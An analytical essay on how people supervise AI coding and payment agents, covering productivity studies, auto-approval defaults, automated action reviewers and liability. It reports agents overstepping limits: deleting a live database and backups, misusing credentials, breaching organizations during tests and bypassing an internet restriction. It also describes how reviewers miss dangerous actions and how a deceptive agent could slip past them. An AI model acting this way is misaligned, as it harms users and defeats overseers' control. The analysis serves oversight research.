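AI tools have increased coding activity more than releases of software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases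 by only 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, the tools raised commits by 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30% increase in releases, though the gap is still very large.

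Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that comes after the coding. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. If code and human effort count equally, and we measure each relative to its starting level, a single stage of production works like this:

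*Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

With the same human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, and the researchers' own model links several such stages. Still, the example shows how a huge gain in coding can produce a modest gain in software.

Some of this human work isn't supervision. Somebody has to decide what to build, polish it and find users, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the big app stores but no increase in total use, and better review wouldn't necessarily increase it. Their results indicate a limit on what agents save overall, but don't measure how much time people spend supervising agents.

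### Longer tasks at OpenAI

As agents take on longer tasks, the developer can save more time on each one but also has more to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Agents may save a lot of time even though people still play a large part in the work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take six hours by hand, spends 10 minutes on instructions, steps in three times for 10 minutes each and reviews the result for an hour. That is 100 minutes of supervision for 360 minutes of work. The researcher would save time on average even if 70% of such tasks failed and had to be redone by hand. With a four-hour review, the researcher would lose time if more than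 about 22% of the tasks failed.

We can't tell from OpenAI's figure which case is closer to the truth, because it counts interventions without giving their length. It also leaves out failed tasks, on which researchers may have spent a lot of time before giving up. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and the company has an obvious interest in showing that its agents are useful.

### Is supervision more tiring than the work it replaces?

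In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers thought agents had lightened their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

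Being responsible for the result adds to the strain. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described having to work harder with AI: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it".

All 14 participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who run several agents at once, reported that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. A survey of 1,488 American workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, found a similar pattern outside programming. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users had experienced mental fatigue from using AI, and that people who used several tools or oversaw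 several agents were most at risk.

People choose to take on some of the extra work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees. She told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that employees took on tasks that used to belong to others, sent prompts during lunch and kept several jobs going at once. They felt momentum at the time but later described being busier and more stretched. A study by He and colleagues found evidence of this in their company's records, where activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

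*The Level 3 Trap*, by the investors Park and Shih (2026), applies the unstable-middle claim to agents, concluding that they should either keep people closely engaged or work alone within a well-defined domain. It relies partly on Google's early trial, which required people to watch constantly and is therefore weak evidence about Level 3. It also cites the engineer Steve Yegge's observation that people get only about three productive hours a day out of directing agents.

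Yegge's figure is an anecdote, but if three hours a day were typical, a developer using the agent would finish about six tasks, since each task in the example takes 31 minutes of the developer's time at 90% success. A developer working by hand finishes eight in an eight-hour day. The agent would then be worth using only if the developer could spend the other five hours on something else, such as programming by hand.

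Self-reports may be wrong in either direction. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with it. The trial used early-2025 tools, and agents have improved a lot since then, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 83% as a measurement of time saved.

### Why this isn't a taxi with a safety driver

A taxi with a safety driver saves no labour, because an hour of driving takes an hour of supervision. In the 90% example, an hour of programming takes 31 minutes of supervision. A taxi company would save the same share of labour if each person supervised about two cars.

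Developers can save time with agents because reviewing code often takes less time than writing it, and because they don't have to watch while the agent works. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review their work in the morning. But the advantage disappears when an action, such as deleting customer data, takes effect immediately, and people are poor at catching those actions in time.

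One person can also direct several agents. If each agent in the example finishes a task every hour, a developer could keep about two of them busy. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. An hour of agent time isn't necessarily an hour of useful work, but no robotaxi company with a safety driver in every car could reach that ratio.

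Removing some of the supervision seems to raise output further. Anthropic reports that business customers who let an automated check approve the agent's actions complete about 25% more pull requests. People can still review the pull requests at the end. But Anthropic sells the agent, and the customers who switched may already have been its heaviest users.

Companies are paying a lot for agents that need supervision. Claude Code for 100 developers, at $856 a month each, costs a company just over $1 million a year. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 76% of developers thought agents were worth their cost, but the survey excluded people who had given up on agents.

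Revenue shows that buyers expect supervised agents to be useful, but it doesn't prove that the agents save time. The company that He and colleagues studied had a public target and set no limit on AI spending, so its developers had little reason to economise. Its AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. If companies keep paying that much once they set budgets and count the hours their staff spend on review, that would be much stronger evidence that supervised agents are worth the money.

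## Are AI agents moving toward full autonomy?

Developers gain most from an agent when they can let it work unsupervised, so they have good reason to hand over more work as they come to trust it. Usage figures from Anthropic suggest that they do, but also show that experienced users step in more often than beginners.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

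Anthropic counts a "turn" from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

The two trends are consistent. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Under auto-approval the agent doesn't wait, so the user has to interrupt it to stop a bad action. The developer repairing the online shop might approve every edit in the first week. A few months later, the same developer might still supervise the agent but let it edit freely, glance at its progress and stop it when it starts rewriting the payment code.

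This new role is closer to Level 2 driving than the old one, because the developer now has to notice a mistake before it takes effect. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is reasonable, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

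The rate is also measured per turn, and a longer turn gives users more time to interrupt. If beginners' turns lasted one minute on average and experienced users' turns lasted three, beginners would interrupt five times in 100 minutes and experienced users three times.

The study also covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to turn off the prompts.

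### How long do agents work alone?

The 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than that, and the median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and newcomers brought different work.

Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Sessions by its staff partly support this. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

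Even when the agent does most of the work, people usually decide what the work should be. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about 12 for users the analysis rated as expert in the task and about five for novices. People who know the work well can apparently delegate more of it at a time, perhaps because they can say exactly what they want.

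The agent also hands decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often asked the user to choose between approaches. Users therefore have to be available to answer, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

The Claude Code figures in both studies come only from interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions along the way. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the figures leave out the sessions in which agents are most likely to work alone. The February study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, which gives a rough idea of wider use. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, with a lower share for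 complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Anthropic treats these estimates as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### An automated check becomes the default

By August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. In these sessions, the agent could act without a human or machine reviewing its actions first. The earlier study measured full auto-approval, which is different, so the two figures can't show a trend.

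Anthropic responded with the automated check that did much better than human testers in its experiment. The company introduced the check as a preview in March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

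The new default takes users who used to approve every action out of most decisions, but it adds supervision for those who used to bypass all checks. The second group may be harder to reach, because users who had already chosen another default either kept it or got at most one prompt asking whether to switch.

Claude can read files, and edit those inside the project, without going through the check. For most other actions, a fast filter looks for possible danger, and a slower step reconsiders anything the filter flagged. Both steps use only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision.

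It is hard to avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, adding the slower step to the fast filter cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real cases of overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Even a low false-alarm rate per action can produce false alarms in many sessions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check works. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 15% of sessions would include a false alarm, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's 10%.

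### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment it can't leave without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Instead, a second agent reviewed them, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user after the other three.

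The user therefore had three requests to answer instead of 720. If the reviewer was right about all seven, a person approving by hand would have needed to find roughly one bad request in every 100, a kind of monitoring people do badly. But the reviewer missed about 10% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looked harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

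OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make automated review the default. In September 2026, OpenAI still advised users of its desktop app to start with human approval for most tasks, and they had to enable automatic review in the settings. Within the company, OpenAI turns on automatic review and requires Codex to stay in the sandbox.

Google's products differ in how much their agents can do without approval. Users of its coding tool Antigravity can choose whether to review all commands and file access, and can set a different policy for each project. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported that certain default settings at launch let the agent run commands automatically. Android Studio, Google's tool for building phone apps, is more restrictive. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, its agent asks before doing anything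 the user hasn't already approved, apart from common commands such as listing files.

| Product | Usual starting point | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and Team plans | An automated check reviews risky actions | What to do when the agent can't find a safe route |
| Codex in OpenAI's desktop app | The agent works freely inside its workspace | Whether it may use the internet or leave the workspace |
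| Google's agent in Android Studio | The agent asks before each new kind of action | Whether to allow the action once or always |

Large companies have moved more slowly. In August Anthropic left the check off by default for Enterprise customers and on cloud platforms so that administrators could review the change, but it planned to turn the check on within about a month. Anthropic limited the new default to particular plans in earlier versions of Claude Code, but the documentation for newer versions describes automated checking as the starting mode in the terminal and mentions no such limit. Enterprise administrators were still due an email before the default changed in Anthropic's other apps. The check stays off for developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform unless they turn it on.

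Administrators can also forbid some commands outright and require human approval for others, such as publishing code, while the automated check handles the rest. However, Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for one form of a publishing command won't catch the same command written another way.

Companies may keep asking users for approval when a mistake would be expensive and the request is easy to judge. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent shop for its user. Before the agent pays, the user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Most people can decide whether to spend $80 on a sweater much more easily than they can tell what a line of code will do.

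### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions because they are trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, including ones where agents misused login details and tried to change a live database. In another case, an agent failed to upload an internal report and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Anthropic says its automated check stopped that attempt.

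More serious incidents happened while companies were testing their own models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents probably attacked another company's systems during a security evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar breaches and traced them to badly configured tests.

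Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more work with its most capable models after an agent got around an internet restriction, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

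These incidents show that safety problems can delay the most capable agents, but they haven't led companies to return agents already on sale to plain assistance. Anthropic made its automated check the default two weeks after disclosing the breaches, and extended it to more apps in October. The incidents happened in the companies' own tests, not in customers' ordinary sessions, so they provide little evidence of how well users supervise agents. They are better evidence that companies need to limit what an agent can access, whoever approves its actions.

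### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Park and Shih want agents either to involve people closely or to work alone in a well-defined domain. They summarize their reasoning as "Accountability – Control = Burnout", meaning that employees answer for an agent's work but can control it only by watching it closely. Park and Shih are venture investors who invite people building such products to contact them, so they have a financial interest in the question.

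Their borrowed label causes some confusion because keeping a close watch on an agent resembles Level 2, but they call it Level 3 and then recommend Level 2 as one of the ways out. They also say a good agent should behave like a good intern, who learns which decisions need the boss and handles the rest. But a boss who waits for those questions is on call, like a Level 3 driver. Their argument is therefore stronger against making people watch constantly than against every arrangement in which an agent asks for help.

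In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues reject full delegation, arguing that the risk to people grows with an agent's autonomy. This is plausible for a given task, since people have fewer chances to catch an agent's mistakes if it acts without asking. The disagreement with Park and Shih is partly about whether a narrow domain can limit the damage enough. An agent might safely work all night if it can only edit a copy of the online shop, but perhaps not if it can also delete customer orders.

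Risk and autonomy don't always rise together. Anthropic had Claude score both from 1 to 10 for groups of similar actions. Routine checks that computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while showing patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are Claude's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated. They suggest that people already give agents more freedom in some low-risk jobs, but they don't show that full autonomy would be safe in other jobs.

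Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work on Tesla's Autopilot, prefers to let the user adjust the agent's autonomy. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he called this an "autonomy slider". Depending on the task, a programmer might accept a suggested line of code, ask for changes to one file or let an agent work across a whole project. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity now offer something similar by letting users choose how much review they want. On this view, supervised agents needn't be a stage on the way to full autonomy, because the same person can change how closely they supervise the same agent from task to task.

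An autonomy slider helps only if people move it when the risk changes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the kind of work made little difference to how much autonomy developers gave their agents. If many people keep one setting, the vendor's default may matter more than the range of settings.

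## Where does the comparison with cars fail?

An AI agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, and a person can often inspect its work before it takes effect. Neither is possible in a car at motorway speed. These differences weaken the claim that the middle is unstable more for some tasks than for others.

Suppose the developer of the online shop gives the same agent two jobs. The first is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The agent works on a private copy, so its changes can't affect customers until the developer publishes them. The second job is paying the shop's suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends money from the company's bank account.

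### What waiting and undoing change

| | Car on a motorway | Refactoring a private copy | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody answers a request for help | The car must stop, perhaps in its lane | The work pauses | The payment pauses, perhaps past its due date |
| Checking before it takes effect | Impossible | The developer can run and read the new code | Possible, one payment at a time |
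| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | The developer deletes the copy | Depends on the bank and the recipient |

Being on call is much easier when the system can wait. A Level 3 driver may have only ten seconds to respond, while an agent that gets stuck at 3 a.m. can wait until the developer wakes up. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, points out that asking still interrupts the person, delays the work and can wear down the user's trust. For supplier payments, these problems are usually small compared with sending money to a fraudster, but the agent will wait only if it detects something wrong with the invoice.

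A deletion can be reversed only while a backup survives. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe an incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a practice version of the system. It deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the database. Messages are even harder to take back, because the recipient may already have read them.

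Sampling also works better for code than for payments. Suppose an agent refactors 200 files and repeats the same mistake in 20 of them. A developer who reads 20 files at random has about an 89% chance of finding the mistake, and can then correct it everywhere. If the agent makes 200 payments and sends one to the wrong account, a person who checks 20 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling deletions or messages has the same weakness, because a single error may cause all the harm.

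People can also choose which decisions need their approval. The shop could require approval for payments above $1,000 and for all new suppliers. But a forged $900 invoice that appears to come from an existing supplier and lists a new account number would trigger neither rule. A rule about deleting files can miss a script that deletes them, and a list of permitted recipients doesn't control what a message contains.

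Limiting what the agent can access is often safer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the agent's tools. The payment agent needs access to the shop's bank account, but the shop could limit any losses by keeping only a week's money in it.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

A driver learns about a crash immediately, but an agent's mistake can stay hidden for weeks. Suppose the refactored code rounds sales tax slightly differently and still passes its tests. The shop might not find out until its accountant prepares the quarterly return. If the payment agent makes 40 payments a day and the accountant checks them once a month, the accountant could have to go through 800 payments to find a single duplicate.

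Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. If an agent changes 10,000 lines of code overnight and a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, the review will take 25 hours. Running several agents makes this worse. Waymo's remote staff each help many cars, but a typical question concerns one street scene and takes seconds to answer. A developer supervising several agents may have to switch from a refactoring job to a disputed invoice and remember the details of both.

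Agents' tasks rarely have a boundary as clear as a mapped city's. The private copy comes close, because the developer can confine the agent to one folder, but much other work involves systems that many people share. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, with nobody approving their actions. When the job was to change one contained thing, such as a branch of code, the agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of work. On shared live systems, such as those that route traffic to a website, they did so in 60% to 77% of runs.

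### Do agents ask when they should?

A Level 3 car has to detect conditions such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, while an agent has to detect that its user has left something out.

Ji and colleagues worded each job in 32 ways, from precise to vague. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a vague phrase like "the old one", only 9% were, and in 75% the agent changed the wrong thing. Agents did ask more questions as the target became less clear.

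However, higher stakes hardly made them more cautious. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained, and in 64.0% when the same job involved a shared or live system and a mistake couldn't be undone. The study didn't include payments, but nothing in its results suggests that an agent would be more careful with a bank account than with a private copy.

Most of these models were small, and some were already old when the study was done. The software around the model also affected how often it asked for clarification. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, the company's own tool, but in 10.5% of runs in another tool, OpenCode.

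More recent models also often broke restrictions they hadn't been told about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and almost always obeyed the restrictions. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but obeyed the restriction in only 4.7%, and they never did both in the same run.

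It would be unfair to call this disobedience, since the agent was never told the rule. But the result shows that a finished task is weak evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. If the developer forgets to put the shop's tax reserve off limits, the agent might use it to pay suppliers, and the developer would see only that the invoices had been paid.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested errands closer to the payment job, using simulated shopping, email and payment apps. Some tasks required approval, for example if a price had gone up. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of the 516 tasks. In the tasks they failed, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 all the answers in advance, its success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%. It could do most of the errands but often failed to get or use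 the information it needed from the user.

Companies can probably improve how agents ask questions. In one test, Pu and colleagues removed two pieces of information from each task. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 38.7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and 80.6% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too much, while Google's Gemini models asked too little. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training a model that matched GPT-5 on coding tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But simulated users always answer and don't get tired of questions.

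### Can another model do the checking?

An automated reviewer is a third option, besides human supervision and no supervision. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught far more planted dangers than people did. A company can also measure its miss rate before relying on it.

If a second model reviews the agent's actions, the user has to trust that model too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* counts another AI as a possible "user", so an agent could ask for approval and get it without any person knowing. The reviewer may still be easier to trust than the agent, because it has a narrower job that a company can test on known cases. But it can miss the same problems the agent misses. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would cut this to 1% if the two made independent mistakes, but only to 5% if the second missed half of what the first missed.

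Independent information can help more than another reviewer. If the agent and the reviewer both rely on the forged invoice, they may both accept the new account number, but a phone call to the supplier would expose the fraud. Ji and colleagues also suggest having the operating system block the most destructive actions or require outside confirmation for them, regardless of the model's output, which protects the user even if every model involved has misinterpreted the task.

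The safety version of the claim therefore carries over well to payments, deletions and messages, where one missed mistake can do lasting damage, but poorly to work on a private copy that somebody tests properly before publishing.

### Does the cost argument carry over?

The case against Level 3 cars is much weaker when applied to agents. An agent can ask for approval without extra hardware like the backup steering and brakes a Level 3 car needs, and the same software can ask before some actions and not others.

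Supervision can still become too expensive as the agent improves. Suppose checking a payment properly takes a minute, costs 50 cents in labour and catches half of the wrong payments. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the average loss is $2,000, each check saves $1 on average. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, it saves 10 cents, which is less than it costs. But at that same error rate, checking a payment where a mistake would lose $50,000 still saves $2.50 on average. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to stop checking small payments and continue checking large ones, which keeps the product between assisted and full autonomy.

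The same reasoning applies to refactoring, though the stakes are lower. The developer may let the agent work alone for hours and review the result only once, before publishing.

### Who answers for a wrong payment?

Britain's law on automated vehicles gives a person on call some immunity because the government has authorised the car to drive itself. AI agents mostly fall under older, more general law. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that few American laws or court decisions mention them.

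The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older model law that 49 American states have adopted, already covers programs that act without human review. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that under this law an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase, but the user may be able to cancel it if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), a contract cannot take this right away.

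This gives companies a legal reason to ask customers to confirm a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is one reason many shopping agents still don't work entirely on their own. Some providers use their terms to disclaim responsibility for what an agent buys, though a court might not enforce terms that make the user responsible for everything. A right to cancel is little help if a fraudster has disappeared with the money.

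Product-liability law could push companies in the same direction. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says a plaintiff might call an agent defective because it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. The plaintiffs in the *Benavides* case made a similar argument about safeguards missing from Autopilot. The law here gives companies a reason to keep a person involved, whereas the legal version of the unstable-middle claim predicts that they will try to avoid shared responsibility.

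Lawyers disagree about who is liable as agents become more autonomous. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, believes the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable under English law. The panel's statement is not binding, and Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that few such cases have reached the courts. By contrast, a lawyer quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money* expects liability to fall on whoever has control. She thinks users will probably bear the first loss, and those who remove approval requirements may take on more legal risk.

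Both views can be right, depending on who chose the level of autonomy. A company looks more responsible for the losses if it sells an agent that sends payments without asking, but the shop's owner does if the owner turned off the approvals. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, modelled on the British approach to vehicles, with liability moving from user to developer as autonomy rises. This is sensible when the developer fixes the level, but harder to apply when users can change it with a setting, perhaps several times in one afternoon.

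It should be easier to tell who was in control of an agent than who was driving during a car's handover, because the agent waits for approval and its log can record who gave it and when. A court may find it harder to decide how much responsibility that approval carries. If the prompt showed an account number but didn't show that the number had changed since the last invoice, blaming the person who clicked "approve" would make them a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

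### The best case on each side

The best argument for the analogy is that it depends on human behaviour, which is the same in a car and at a computer. People check a machine less when it rarely fails, and once they stop checking, they rely on it to detect its own limits. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) concludes that agents should pass through supervised stages, as it says cars did, and that human oversight should be reduced only as evidence of their safety grows. It predicts that agents will advance faster than cars because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower.

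Their advice to wait for evidence is good, but the history of cars supports it less clearly than they suggest. Waymo reached driverless service without first selling supervised cars to the public, and the supervised cars that people own have not yet become driverless. Feedback also tends to come faster in refactoring, where tests may take minutes, than in payments, where a mistake may not show up until the end of the month.

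The best argument against the analogy extends Karpathy's idea of an autonomy slider. One agent can work at several levels of supervision within the same job. It can refactor code alone, ask before publishing and have no access to the bank. The product has no single level of autonomy, so it is hard to say what being pushed out of the middle would mean. For most coding work, I find this argument more convincing than the analogy.

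The objection to the comparison with cars is much less convincing for a payment agent that runs overnight with one broad permission. Its owner is on call, much like a Level 3 driver, and has to rely on the agent to ask for help. If the agent doesn't recognise that an invoice is forged, it will pay it while the owner is asleep.
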